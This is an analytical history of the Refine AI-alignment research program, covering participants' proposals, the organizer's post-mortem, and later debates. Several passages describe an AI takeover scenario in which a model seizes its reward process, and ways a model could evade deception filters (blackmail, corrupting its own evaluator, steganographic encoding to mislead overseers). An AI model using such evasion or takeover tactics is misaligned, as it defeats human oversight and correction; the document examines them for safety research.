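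The first reader asked whether such an agent would still be maximizing something. The second reader's description of its decision rule shows that it would, and F is itself a proxy for the right way to read people's values. The second reader hoped the AI would correct small mistakes in F, which only works if F is already nearly right.

Chin's post didn't propose a new approach, and he didn't claim that it did. His conclusion is close to the question behind Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, whether an AI will divide up the world in the same way as people. The post is more interesting as evidence about Refine's selection criteria. Shimi had assumed that applicants would already understand the problem well enough. Chin had done most of the standard introductory reading but, by his own account, still didn't understand the problem that well. Conversations at Refine helped him, but he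 was learning what the problem was when, under the July plan, participants were expected to be nearly ready to propose solutions.

### Engineering safety applied to AI

A week later, Chin drew on the background he thought had misled him. In *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, he introduced the methods engineers use to prevent industrial accidents and asked what they might offer AI safety. He expected the post to be useful only as a productive mistake.

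The methods build on Heinrich's law, which states that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Chin thought the exact numbers unimportant. What matters is that a company can reduce major accidents by reducing the near misses. To do this, engineers look for hazards (anything that could cause harm, such as a loose cable on the floor) and rank them on a grid by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Chin then went through several other tools and suggested a use for each in AI:

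| Tool | How engineers use it | Chin's suggestion for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification study | Before starting work, list the hazards, their causes and their consequences, and assign someone to deal with each | Ask how developers built a model, what they don't know about it, what it will have access to and how it could fail |
| Bow-tie diagram | Put the accident in the middle, with barriers against its causes on the left and barriers against its consequences on the right | Ask whether there is an off switch, and how likely it is to work |
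| Swiss cheese model | Stack several imperfect barriers so that the holes in them don't line up | Combine partial solutions, such as tools for inspecting a model and limits on how hard it optimizes |
| Change management | Have people from several disciplines review every change to a system | Check what more parameters or new training data do to a model's behavior |
| Hierarchy of controls | Eliminate a hazard if possible, and otherwise fall back on weaker measures, with protective equipment last | If nobody can make a model honest, try to elicit what it knows |

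Chin assumed that AI would improve slowly. In his scenario, systems never become fully aligned and cause increasingly serious accidents, but people have time to learn from each one. He said the tools might not apply if the first AGI quickly improved itself and wiped everyone out. He also thought the tools might suit predictable, tool-like AI better than powerful agents, and might even distract people from the hard part of the problem.

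Chin's tools have serious limits when applied to AI. Near misses help engineers because they have the same causes as major accidents. A corroded pipe, for example, leaks a little before it bursts. An AI system that behaves well for as long as people can still correct it gives no such warning, and its developers could take the lack of near misses as proof that their safety measures work. The Swiss cheese model has a related weakness. The holes in two barriers seldom line up by chance, but a capable system could look for a path through both. The tools rely on at least two of the assumptions that Shimi had told the cohort to question the week before, namely that engineers can estimate the forces involved and that they can fail safely and try again.

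The readers who commented were friendlier. One had been trying to explain why a sudden jump in AI capabilities deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and was glad to be able to cite the "improbable" and "intolerable" square on an engineer's grid. The same reader wanted every AI developer to test new models in a secure environment before release, to gain time between when a model could start improving itself and when someone lets it. A second reader passed on a safety blogger's criticism of such grids. The second reader had found no way to build perfect safety without severely limiting new capabilities, and thought the next best thing was to react well when problems appear.

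Chin mentioned that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already put the Swiss cheese model on the cover of a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Chin added practical knowledge of how engineers carry out these procedures. In September he took Hendrycks's online ML Safety Course and published a summary and a long assessment of it. On 31 October, in *Embedding safety in ML development*, he returned to the bow-tie diagram and defined the danger more precisely, as a misaligned AI that both optimizes strongly and has influence over the world. Without a solution to the alignment problem, eliminating either the strong optimization or the influence would in theory be enough. Chin thought this was probably impossible, because strong AI systems are more useful than weak ones and people will keep building them, so he suggested barriers against both. He said that many of the ideas came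 from a paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, and that he aimed to put them in commonsense terms for developers.

Chin's other two posts were also attempts to clarify the field. In *Levels of goals and alignment*, from the third blog post day, he explained how he understood some of its terminology and warned that he was highly uncertain. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* came out on 4 November. When he first read about AI safety, posts that took a particular research agenda for granted had confused him, and he wrote that he had cleared up many of these confusions by talking to people, especially at Refine. The guide is useful to newcomers because it helps them understand existing agendas, but that is nearly the opposite of starting a new one.

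### Bricman's tests against a takeover story

Bricman began writing about his own proposals in the second week. In machine learning, researchers compare methods by running them on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* is his attempt to do the same for alignment, using detailed stories about AI disasters as the test problems. A proposal does well if it lowers the estimated chance of extinction compared with minimal safety efforts. He preferred stories about systems built with ordinary machine learning because he found them more plausible than stories about ideal agents or brain-like designs.

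He used a scenario by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do science through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Alex first learns to predict data and imitate humans, then learns mainly from rewards people give it for a wide range of tasks. Alex seems safe in the laboratory, so Magma connects it to the internet. But Alex understands its situation well enough to see that it can get high reward more reliably by taking control of how Magma gives out rewards, and it does so in a way that people can't reverse.

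#### Filtering out deception

Bricman's first proposal was the latent resonator, a filter on the model's internal activity. As Alex works on a problem, its internal state changes, and a filter can amplify some patterns of change and dampen others. Engineers can combine filters using logical operations. A conjunction keeps only the patterns that all the combined filters amplify, a disjunction keeps those that any of them amplifies, and a negation dampens whatever the original filter amplified.

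Magma's engineers would ask Alex to solve the same problems many times, with variations such as different wording or added noise. They would choose problems that Alex can solve either with or without deception. What all the attempts have in common should include the skills the problems require and exclude any deception that happened only some of the time. However, Alex might notice the procedure and deceive every time, so the deception would remain. Bricman suggested that the engineers could instead give Alex many different tasks that strongly reward deception, isolate the pattern that the attempts share, and negate it. They would then install the resulting filter in several places inside the model, or reward Alex for internal activity that fits it.

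Bricman listed many ways for this to fail and had a partial reply to most of them. Alex might learn a different kind of deception for every topic, leaving no common pattern to find. The engineers could then measure how much of the model's capacity was in use, which might reveal the extra skills. They could also combine all the kinds of deception they found and negate the combination. Alex might write its deceptive plans in a document to keep them out of its internal activity, but it would have to reread them before acting on them. It might also blackmail people instead of deceiving them. Some deception would remain in any case, because a filter only dampens a pattern. If deception shares parts with useful skills, a stronger filter would make Alex less capable, and a company might not accept that loss.

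#### A charter and its opposite

The other proposal in the post was the deontic array, which scores a model's actions against written moral principles. People first collect a large charter of principles from many sources, including a lot of repetition and some contradictions. A program then writes an anti-charter containing the negation of every principle. Next, a model that can handle both text and actions estimates whether each principle is a more likely continuation of Alex's actions than its negation. For example, if Alex has just told a user about its own mistake, "one should be honest" should be rated more likely than "one should not be honest". The result becomes part of Alex's reward.

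To find gaps in the charter, the developers would temporarily remove some principles and test, in an isolated environment, whether the remaining principles still prevent Alex from violating the removed ones. If not, they would add more principles in that area.

How Alex could game the scoring depends on which model does it. If Alex scores itself, it could learn to see moral principles behind anything it does. An earlier version of Alex would be harder to fool, but Alex might deliberately corrupt itself so that a copy of its present self would be more lenient when used as a later evaluator. A separate model would prevent this, though Alex could still find actions that look moral to that model only because of its quirks.

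Alex might also accept a bad moral score to get a large reward from its human raters. Bricman suggested combining the two scores with a geometric mean, which falls much further than an ordinary average when one score is low. If the score from the human raters is 100 and the score from the charter is 1, the ordinary average is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. But this would also limit people who have good reasons to overrule the charter. He also worried that the charter would permanently fix one group's moral views, and thought Kosoy's proposal of having an AI serve the people who existed before it might share this problem.

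Bricman found the exercise valuable because it forced him to work out how each proposal would be applied. It worked less well as a test, because he invented the proposals, chose Alex's countermoves and decided how well each patch would work, so whenever he found a failure he could add another measure. He admitted that such estimates are messy and depend on the rater's imagination, but argued that even a noisy signal helps to decide which ideas to pursue. His argument would be more convincing if someone else had played Alex. The post drew only two comments. A reader was glad to see work on moral philosophy and suggested a thorough literature review, and Bricman replied that he was considering one.

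The post differs from existing work mainly in its methods. Cotra had already written the scenario, and Hubinger was already looking for ways to rule out deception inside a model. But few people in alignment would have thought of combining filters by logical operations to isolate deception, an idea that came from a field Bricman knew and most of them didn't. Shimi had selected for unusual sources of ideas in the hope of getting work like this.

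### Translating a model's thoughts

In September Bricman began a series of posts that he called a living collection of proposals. One proposal, oversight leagues, has an AI system and its evaluator improve by competing with each other. Another, ideological inference engines, starts from some moral statements and derives others by a fixed procedure. Both are meant to arrive at human values without anyone writing them down at the start. Both also require people to trust the procedure instead of the goal, which Bricman saw as a shortcoming.

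In his post for the third blog post day, he tried to avoid this with what he called representational tethers, which were meant to make a model think in terms that people can understand. His first assumption was that human thoughts consist of brain activity and could be reconstructed from it with enough data. The second was that the model has a bottleneck, a point in its structure through which all the information it is processing has to pass in compressed form. The third was that nobody will find an exact definition of human values before powerful AI arrives.

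The method comes from machine translation. To check a translation from English into Chinese without a Chinese speaker, one can translate it back and compare the result with the original. A good translation is adequate, meaning that it preserves the sense, and fluent, meaning that it reads naturally. Bricman wanted to train two translators along with the model. One would turn the contents of the bottleneck into a human form, either brain activity or written language, and the other would turn the result back. With z for the contents of the bottleneck, A and B for the two translators, and D for the distance between a translation and real human data, training would minimize something like

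L = L(task) + a · ‖z − B(A(z))‖² + f · D(A(z)).

The first term is the model's ordinary training objective. The middle term measures what is lost in translating and then translating back, and the last measures how unnatural the translation is. The weights a and f determine how much each of these counts.

Neither requirement is enough without the other. A translator could encode every internal state of the model as a long sequence of two brain states standing for 0 and 1, which would preserve all the information but look nothing like human thinking. Or it could produce natural brain activity unrelated to what the model was processing. The model can do well on both requirements only if its concepts are fairly close to human ones. Bricman also suggested replacing z with the version translated back, at least some of the time, so that the model would need a good translation to do its main task.

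Bricman considered three ways for people to follow the translated thoughts. They could learn the model's internal language, if the designers made it sparse and composed of distinct symbols. They could have the translated brain activity induced in their own brains, though no existing technology could do this with nearly enough precision. Or they could read the thoughts as text. Bricman found text by far the most realistic, though he expected it to capture less of human thought than enough brain data would. Public collections of brain data covered only about 30,000 people, each for a very short time.

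The post received no comments, so the objections to it are mostly Bricman's own. A model's thoughts might take an hour to read for every second of processing, or be as hard to follow as a modern biochemistry textbook would be for a sixteenth-century scribe. Developers could penalize long or specialized translations, but this would restrict the model to thoughts that people can have, and a competitor might drop the restriction to get ahead.

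The possibility Bricman took most seriously was that the translators might use ordinary language as a code. If both swap "red" and "blue", no information is lost in translating back, and most sentences still sound natural. He doubted this was a big problem. Red has associations that blue lacks, such as romance, so a swap would make some texts sound odd. A code that stayed natural in every context would have to match human concepts almost exactly. He asked for a counterexample and thought an old project of Leake's on hiding messages in text might provide one.

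Hidden messages do seem to be a counterexample. If a sentence has eight equally natural phrasings, the choice among them can carry three bits of information, and a text of 100 such sentences can carry 300 bits that no reader notices. In ELK's vault example, the first translator could write "the vault is full" in one wording when the vault is full and in another when someone has tampered with the camera. The second translator recovers the truth exactly and the text is fluent, so the translators satisfy both terms of the objective while misleading the reader. Bricman mentioned that machine translation systems learn the right correspondence from a limited set of sentence pairs that people have matched. Developers could do the same here, but only for situations that people understand, and the tampered camera is dangerous because people don't understand that situation.

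Representational tethers were probably the most developed new idea in the participants' posts. Bricman compared them with half a dozen other projects, several of which had similar aims. The Visible Thoughts Project, for example, wanted to train language models on stories in which people had written out the characters' thoughts, and Eric Drexler had recently proposed making the internal representations of AI systems more like language. Bricman's version needed no specially written data, and unlike Wentworth's work it didn't depend on different minds arriving at the same concepts independently. He also noted that researchers could test parts of it on existing models. Few ideas from the program could have been tested that directly, but the plan for Refine had no obvious place for such tests.

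By the end of September Bricman had turned to what he called coupled optimizers, the subject of *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* and *Boolean Primitives for Coupled Optimizers*. His remaining posts were *Steelmining via Analogy*, *Interlude: But Who Optimizes The Optimizer?* and *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*. Refine was meant to supply feedback, but Bricman still got little from outside the program, since at least five of his nine posts received no comments. He thanked Shimi, Gietelink Oldenziel, Leake and Chin, all from the program, for their comments on representational tethers.

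### Leake's capability thresholds

Leake wrote about proposals that give an AI a mathematically defined goal. *Ordering capability thresholds*, written for the third blog post day, is about the order in which an AI would pass certain thresholds as it becomes more capable, perhaps by improving itself. These include the ability to destroy everything, which Leake labels Doom, and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which means enough power over everyone else that nobody can stop it. DSA < Doom would mean that the AI gains this advantage at a lower level of capability than it needs to destroy everything.

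Leake's example of a goal was PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal that an AI should work out which agents existed before it and what they want. It matters a great deal whether an AI with this goal can work out what PreDCA requires before it is able to do irreversible harm. If it can, it will know whose wishes to respect by the time its mistakes could be fatal. Otherwise, there is a period in which it can destroy the world but has only a rough idea of its goal. How dangerous that period is depends on whether the AI, when uncertain, leaves things alone until it knows more or acts on its best guess.

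People who disagree about AI risk can also use this notation to state exactly where they differ. Someone who thinks no AI could be powerful enough to destroy the world can write Max < Doom, where Max is the highest capability any AI could reach. Leake strongly disagreed with that claim but noted that the framework can express it.

The framework is simplest if capability is a single quantity that rises over time, but actual systems are often much better at some things than at others. One AI might be brilliant at mathematics and clumsy at influencing people, and another the reverse, so they would pass the same thresholds in different orders. Designers would partly control the order, which could be useful because they could try to start by training the skills that the goal requires.

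Leake chose PreDCA because it seemed potentially promising, and noted that the same analysis would work for other formal goals or alignment strategies. The question about order was Leake's own, but PreDCA was the work of Kosoy, who was one of Shimi's five models and one of the program's judges. Leake took it up without being assigned it, which suggests that newcomers can adopt an established researcher's way of seeing the problem without having that person as a mentor.

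The Alignment Forum's list also includes *confusion about alignment requirements* and Leake's *my current outlook on AI risk mitigation*.

### Gietelink Oldenziel and Linsefors

Gietelink Oldenziel's first post was called *All the posts I will never write*. When Shimi announced the results of the first blog post day, the link to it led to an error page, and a reader asked whether this was deliberate. Gietelink Oldenziel had accidentally turned the post back into a draft while trying to add to it. For the third blog post day, he published *Refine Blogpost Day #3: The shortforms I did write*. (Shortforms are brief, informal notes on LessWrong.) On 25 October he followed it with a short post, *Refine: what helped me write more?*

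The post about unwritten posts has 54 points, the highest score of any participant's post on LessWrong's list. Chin's admission that he had misunderstood the problem is second with 53, and his assessment of the ML Safety Course is third with 50. None of these was a worked-out proposal. Bricman's post on representational tethers got 30 points and the one on ideological inference engines got 6. Shimi had argued that readers prefer finished-looking work and discourage people from publishing fragments. These readers evidently didn't mind fragments, but they gave less attention to long proposals with unfamiliar names, the kind of writing Refine most needed them to criticize. The scores are a poor measure of quality, since checking a technical proposal takes much longer than enjoying a list of ideas.

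Linsefors published *How I think about alignment* on the first day. It drew 11 comments, more than any other participant's post on the list. In September, Shimi mentioned that one participant had not written anything for the third day because they were trying out a research support role. He gave no name, but it must have been Linsefors, since the other four had all posted. Acknowledgments in the others' posts give some idea of this kind of help. Bricman thanked Linsefors for discussions that led to his post on risk scenarios, and Chin thanked Linsefors for feedback on his newcomer's guide.

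## The organizer's verdict of November 2022 and the objections to it

Conjecture published Shimi's post-mortem on 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished. Shimi measured the program against the aim he had started with, to create more conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and reported where the five participants stood:

- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but the bets were not radically different from established approaches.
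- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field rather than doing its research.
- One felt unprepared to work directly on alignment and wanted to learn more first.

Shimi did not say which participant was which. He wrote that, judged by the original aim alone, the result was 0 out of 5 and the pilot had failed.

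Three of the participants fell short because they had no settled research direction to judge, and two because theirs resembled existing work. Shimi's July argument that newcomers absorb their assumptions from mentors doesn't easily explain this resemblance, since Refine had no mentor with an agenda to pass on. Newcomers may pick up the field's assumptions from what they read and whom they talk to, or three months may be too short to move far from the ideas they started with.

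### What the participants gained

Shimi was pleased with much else about the program. All the participants had become more productive, some at writing and others at revising their ideas. They had met many alignment researchers and other newcomers, and had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. He had learned a lot about management in a short time. He expected most, if not all, of the five to make relevant contributions to the field.

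In a survey at the end, all five participants said that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. This is weak evidence, because they were answering a mentor who had worked with them for three months and had planned to help them find grants or jobs, and five answers are hard to keep anonymous. They were also comparing Refine with whatever they would have done by default, which for some could have been studying alone, so their answers don't show whether an apprenticeship would have been better still.

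The other evidence came from several alignment researchers outside the program, who told Shimi that the participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. Conjecture adds in a footnote that some participants were already working in alignment, so part of that understanding may have predated the program. There was also negative feedback, but Shimi thought the praise counted for more because people in the field are so negative by default.

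Whether that is right depends on how freely researchers give praise. Suppose they praise half of the promising newcomers and a tenth of the others. Praise is then five times as likely for a promising newcomer, and criticism is 1.8 times as likely for an unpromising one. Together, one favorable and one unfavorable comment count in the newcomer's favor by nearly three to one. But people often soften their opinions when talking to a colleague about his own students. If they praise 80 percent of the promising newcomers and 60 percent of the others, the same two comments count against the newcomer by three to two.

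Shimi did not publish the evaluations of the five judges he had lined up in July. He also did not name or quote the researchers behind the feedback, or say how many there were. He had asked the judges whether they found the work exciting, but the praise he reported was for how well participants understood the problem. A good student of the existing agendas could earn that praise without having any new ideas.

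### Three faults in the execution

Shimi attributed the failure to a "lack of optimization", meaning that he had not pushed hard enough toward the stated aim.

Shimi thought the problem began with where he advertised. He had used websites, Slack groups and Discord servers belonging to effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), and the applicants were alike in many ways. He had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist, for example, without seeking them out. He said that every training program he knew of had this problem. Even PIBBSS, which had a more varied cohort, had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

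Chin had done most of the standard reading and still arrived with a basic misunderstanding of the problem. If wider advertising had attracted a sociologist who had never heard of alignment, that person would probably have needed more time than he did, so recruiting such people only makes sense for a program that teaches more or lasts longer.

Shimi also thought he had selected for the wrong things. He now believed that a program should require four traits if its participants are expected to work independently as soon as it ends. Applicants should want to do conceptual alignment research as soon as possible, be able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, come up with their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. This list puts more weight on temperament than his April criteria, which were resourcefulness, unusual ideas and an understanding of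 alignment. He wrote that most of the cohort did well by the new standards, but that everyone needed to improve on at least one trait.

That is a strict standard. If half of all applicants have each trait, and the traits are independent, only one applicant in 16 has all four, so filling a cohort of five would take about 80 applicants. Shimi also drew up the list after he knew how the first cohort had turned out. One participant had moved toward field-building and another wanted to study more, which would explain why he asked for people who want to start research immediately. He would have had to select another cohort by the list to find out whether it predicts anything.

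The remaining fault Shimi found was in the teaching. He wanted participants to have a gears-level model of alignment, an understanding detailed enough to say how each part of the problem affects the others. He had mostly discussed unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance with them and given feedback on their ideas. He now thought they should have started with explicit exercises, such as setting out step by step how their work would lead to a solution. They should also have spent time early on looking for holes in models of alignment, and made a broad survey of the state of the art. He wrote that all five eventually gained a deep understanding, but late, so he had to spend a lot of effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

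This diagnosis fits Chin's posts, most of which are attempts to clarify the problem and the field's terms and methods. Shimi's remedy would also have restored much of the teaching he had cut between April and July.

### Teaching the field without its assumptions

The tour of the state of the art is hard to reconcile with Refine's purpose. Shimi had wanted to keep newcomers from taking on their teachers' assumptions, but someone who starts with a thorough tour of existing agendas will learn to describe the problem in those agendas' terms. Two of the five participants had ended up close to established approaches even without such a tour.

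He could answer that studying many agendas affects students differently from training in one. A student who has heard only Kosoy's account may assume that an alignment theory needs a mathematical model of agents. Hearing Byrnes's account the next day shows the student that this is a choice.

The answer works only for assumptions on which the agendas disagree. When the agendas share an assumption, a student who meets it in five accounts is likely to take it for a fact about the problem. Shimi needed participants to accept the shared premises that describe real difficulties, but more teaching by members of a small community will not distinguish those premises from the community's habits.

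His suggestion to look for holes early could help here if participants applied it to the established agendas as well as their own ideas. It could also make them drop ideas too soon. Shimi had defended proposals that fail in useful ways, and someone practiced at finding fatal flaws may never write one down.

The three faults Shimi listed all concern how well he used the three months, and the program's length is not among them. He seems to have thought that better applicants and better teaching could have produced the researchers he wanted in that time. Outreach to unrelated disciplines and a broad survey of the field would both have left participants less time for their own research.

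### The doubt about the aim

Shimi had so far assumed that Refine's aim was right, but later in the post-mortem he said he no longer thought so, or was at least suspicious of aims "that look as instrumental as this one". Creating researchers and research directions does not solve alignment. Somebody still has to find out what concretely would solve it and what sort of person is suited to doing that, and a program like Refine leaves these questions to the next generation.

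He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, since new researchers train others and the effect compounds. Even with little time, it could make sense for someone with no ideas about the hard questions. But he had an idea, because his epistemology team at Conjecture was studying how to tackle alignment and why it is hard. He also thought that he was doing a worse job than nearly every other field-builder he knew, and that the only special thing he brought was his way of thinking, which he could share without running a program.

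None of this depends on how the cohort did. If all five participants had left with original agendas, Shimi could still have argued that his time was better spent on the epistemology team. He could also have made the claim about time in July, when he already thought there was little time left.

Shimi's decision in November was also in tension with the July plan. He had wanted many people looking in different places, but now he put his effort into one approach, his own. He could say that his team was trying to find out where people should look, which would make everyone else's search more effective. But studying how to do alignment research is instrumental too. It helps only if researchers use the results, just as training helps only if the trainees do good work. His approach did have the advantage of being neglected, since several groups were training researchers and hardly anyone was doing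 what his team did.

Shimi gave three reasons for not planning another cohort. Running Refine so that it fully aimed at new agendas would take more effort. He thought SERI MATS was doing a great job of increasing the number of conceptual researchers and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He also considered the epistemology team's work far more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

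Only the first reason comes from running Refine, and it supports changing the program as much as ending it. The reason about SERI MATS is weak if one still accepts the July plan, which treated apprenticeships as part of the problem. The reason about the epistemology team explains most of the decision. Shimi was Refine's designer and only mentor, so another cohort would have taken months away from the work he now thought mattered most, and he named no one who could replace him.

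### How much five results can show

A fairly good program could still score 0 out of 5. If each participant independently has the same probability p of leaving with a radically different agenda, the probability that none of the five does is (1 − p)⁵. That is 59 percent if p is 10 percent, and 33 percent if p is 20 percent.

A success rate of about 45 percent is the highest that the result leaves reasonably open, because at that rate all five participants would fail 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The cohort is therefore good evidence against a program that succeeds with half its participants, which would fail with all five only 3 percent of the time. It is weak evidence about whether the true rate is 2 percent or 20 percent. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the lower one a probability of about 73 percent.

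Ruling out a 10 percent success rate by the same standard would have required 29 participants, none of whom succeeded. That would have meant six cohorts of five, or about a year and a half of continuous work for one mentor.

Assuming that the participants succeeded or failed independently makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They had the same mentor, curriculum and recruiting channels, so whatever held one back may have held back all of them. Shimi attributes what went wrong mostly to shared causes like these. If half of all such cohorts produced nobody and members of the other half each succeeded 40 percent of the time, the average success rate would still be 20 percent, but the chance of no successes in a cohort of five would rise from 33 percent to 54 percent.

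Refine could also be worth funding at a low success rate. If 10 percent of participants succeeded, it would need ten on average for each success. At about $9,000 each, their pay would come to $90,000 plus travel and housing, roughly what Wentworth reported earning in a year. A new agenda as good as his would be cheap at that price. The larger sacrifice would be two cohorts' worth of Shimi's time, which is what he objected to.

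Refine also had no comparison group. Shimi did not know how many newcomers find a radically different agenda after three months of working alone or under a mentor. The number is probably close to zero, in which case the score does not distinguish Refine from the alternatives. SERI MATS might have scored 0 on the same test, though it was not trying to produce such agendas. A proper comparison was not feasible anyway, because reliably telling a 20 percent rate from a 10 percent rate by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 people in each group, several times as many as the whole field of conceptual researchers.

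Shimi also gave his score very early. He counted one participant as a failure who was still building a research bet, although the outcome was unknown. The researchers he held up as models had needed much longer than three months. An assessment of Wentworth or Byrnes after three months might well have matched his assessment of the cohort.

Finally, the same person designed the program, mentored everyone in it and graded the result. People in that position usually grade too kindly, so the harsh score is more believable. It also took some honesty to publish a failure when he could have led with the survey and the 25 posts. But he never defined "radically different" and did not match outcomes to people, so a reader cannot identify the two research bets he had in mind and check whether they fit the description. He was also arguing in the same post that he should be doing something else, and a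 low score supported that argument better than a mixed one would have. There is no sign that this influenced him, but an outside grader would have guarded against it.

### Whether SERI MATS could take over

One reader of the post-mortem on Conjecture's LessWrong page admired SERI MATS but doubted that it was a substitute for Refine. SERI MATS matched every newcomer with a mentor and did not ask for radically different agendas, although some mentors might encourage them. It recruited almost entirely from the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities, and seemed to favor people with earlier work or connections there. The reader granted that Refine had recruited from the same communities, but expected a second version to recruit outside them. The reader also asked which of Refine's lessons Shimi hoped SERI MATS would adopt, and whether someone should fill the gap Refine left.

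Shimi replied that he had already shared some of his ideas with the organizers and believed they would use them in a future round. He had mainly told them that productive mistakes are important, which he thought would slightly counter the emphasis on mentors, and that most scientific progress looks messy in historical detail, for which he gave a short reading list. It seemed to him that the organizers were also trying to give participants a broader view of the field than their own mentor's. He expected them to ask him for feedback if they ever planned something like Refine.

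The main thing the organizer did not expect SERI MATS to provide was access to people with very different backgrounds, and he thought PIBBSS had a real chance of providing it. He added that Refine now seemed less useful to him because most of the programs he named (SERI MATS, PIBBSS and ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) had not existed or had not been well established when he thought of it.

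The reply mostly doesn't address the reader's point about new agendas. A reading list and a wider view of the field may make an apprentice more critical of a mentor's assumptions, but the apprentice still spends the program working on the mentor's agenda. ARENA, as its full name suggests, trains engineers. Together, the three programs covered much of what Refine had done, but none shared its central aim. If Shimi had still considered that aim important, he would have had good reason to look for someone to take it over.

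Another reader, who had taken part in the pilot of SERI MATS in 2021 and 2022, remembered it as more open-ended and more interested in diversity than later rounds. The reader had found this helpful, but was not sure that the organizers had intended it or that the later focus on apprenticeship was a mistake. This account counts against Shimi's hope that SERI MATS would absorb his ideas, because the program had been moving away from them as it grew.

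### The argument over the bar in 2024

The dispute came up again in May 2024, in the comments on a LessWrong post by staff of MATS (formerly SERI MATS). *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) described the kinds of people that safety teams wanted to hire. Some readers objected to letting those preferences shape the training of researchers, and Refine came up in the discussion as an attempt at something different.

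Joe Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, linked to the post-mortem and said he considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. He thought it "a bit harsh" to count only genuinely new directions. He expected that even a program that did everything right would have a very low hit rate by that measure, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. He had talked to Shimi about it more than a year earlier, and Shimi had thought there was little to add to the post.

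TsviBT, the LessWrong user Collman was replying to, proposed a bar that was "even lower, or at least different". Under it, established alignment thinkers would judge how far along participants seemed to be toward developing promising new directions. They would look for people who are relentlessly resourceful, including in how they do research, who can generate many ideas and discard the bad ones, and who don't avoid the hard parts of the problem.

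The score changes a good deal with the bar:

| What counts as success | Result for Refine |
|---|---|
| A radically different agenda (Shimi, November 2022) | 0 of 5 |
| A research bet worth funding for six months (the April 2022 call) | At most 2 of 5 at the time of the post-mortem |
| A research direction of one's own, including a variation on existing work (Collman's most common success) | 2 of 5, with one still undecided |
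| Good progress toward a promising new direction, in the opinion of established thinkers (TsviBT) | Unknown |

The arithmetic supports Collman's objection. If a well-run program would have a hit rate of around 10 percent, the most likely number of successes among five people is zero, so Shimi learned very little from getting that result. But Collman's more generous standard abandons what set Refine apart. SERI MATS could also produce people who work on variations of existing approaches, and its mentors knew those approaches well. Two such people out of five would be a decent result for a training program, but it wouldn't justify having Refine in particular. Collman also had a reason to be lenient toward experiments like Refine, since he has said elsewhere that he likes to see exploration because little technical work on alignment seems promising to him.

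TsviBT's bar has the advantage that someone could apply it after three months, because habits of work show up sooner than agendas do. A grader could also check some years later whether the people who had seemed promising did anything new. The closest judgment in the post-mortem is that several researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply, which doesn't mean they were on the way to a new approach. The bar would also bring back the difficulty with Shimi's original choice of judges. And it is much easier to pass, since participants only have to seem likely to produce something new.

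Collman and TsviBT agreed that three months was clearly too short. This criticism is more serious than any of Shimi's, because better recruiting and teaching would not have fixed the problem. With a longer program, however, someone capable of starting a new agenda could lose a year of original work by spending it in the wrong program. Collman said that whoever ran a longer program would have to meet a high standard, and that he would be comfortable running one only if participants had enough freedom that it did not leave them less productive than they would have been elsewhere.

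TsviBT took the risk seriously but thought an organizer could reduce it enough for another attempt to be worthwhile, if only for what people would learn from it. He offered to help with design and grant applications, and perhaps to mentor, if someone else took the lead.

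## What the participants, the organizer and Conjecture did next, 2023 to 2026

The later work of Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel is the best reason to reconsider Shimi's score. Leake started an organization to develop a proposal for giving an AI system a mathematically defined goal. Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote the agenda of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, and later organized conferences and training for other researchers.

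### Leake's formal goal

Leake's organization, Orthogonal, is a European nonprofit that works on agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are. In its founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, the group said it expected to make significant progress on alignment within months to years.

In May 2023, about six months after Refine, Leake, who wrote on LessWrong as carado, explained the plan in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023). The plan was to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Leake reached this plan by working backward to the present from a remotely plausible story of how the world avoids disaster. Refine's ten-week loop had mostly run the other way, from an idea to its possible uses. In the Refine post-mortem, Shimi recommended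 exercises much like Leake's for any future program.

Orthogonal's main candidate for the goal was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). Suppose that, just once, Ana receives a file on Monday containing a question and saves a file on Friday containing her answer. The formal goal defines A(q) as what Friday's file would have contained if Monday's file had contained the question q instead. This imaginary Ana can be asked anything, including what an AI should aim for. A week is too short to answer that, but Ana can end the week by writing notes, which can serve as the next question. If the first question is q₁, the second week gives A(A(q₁)), and fifty such weeks give her about a year of thought. Her final answer is a rule for scoring possible futures, and the AI's goal is to get a high score.

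The AI only has to estimate how those fifty weeks would end, without running them, and its estimate should improve as it becomes more capable. Leake had asked at Refine, about Kosoy's proposal, whether an AI can work out what its goal requires before it is able to do irreversible harm, and the same question applies here.

The reason for using files came up in the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, after a reader raised the classic exercise of designing an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. A reply on Orthogonal's behalf argued that this is harder than alignment, because the designer has to define a diamond in terms that will still work if the AI revises its understanding of physics. A file is an easier target because it is a definite string of data with a causal connection to a person. The drawback is that this goal gives that person all the power,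 so if Ana wanted diamonds, the AI would make diamonds.

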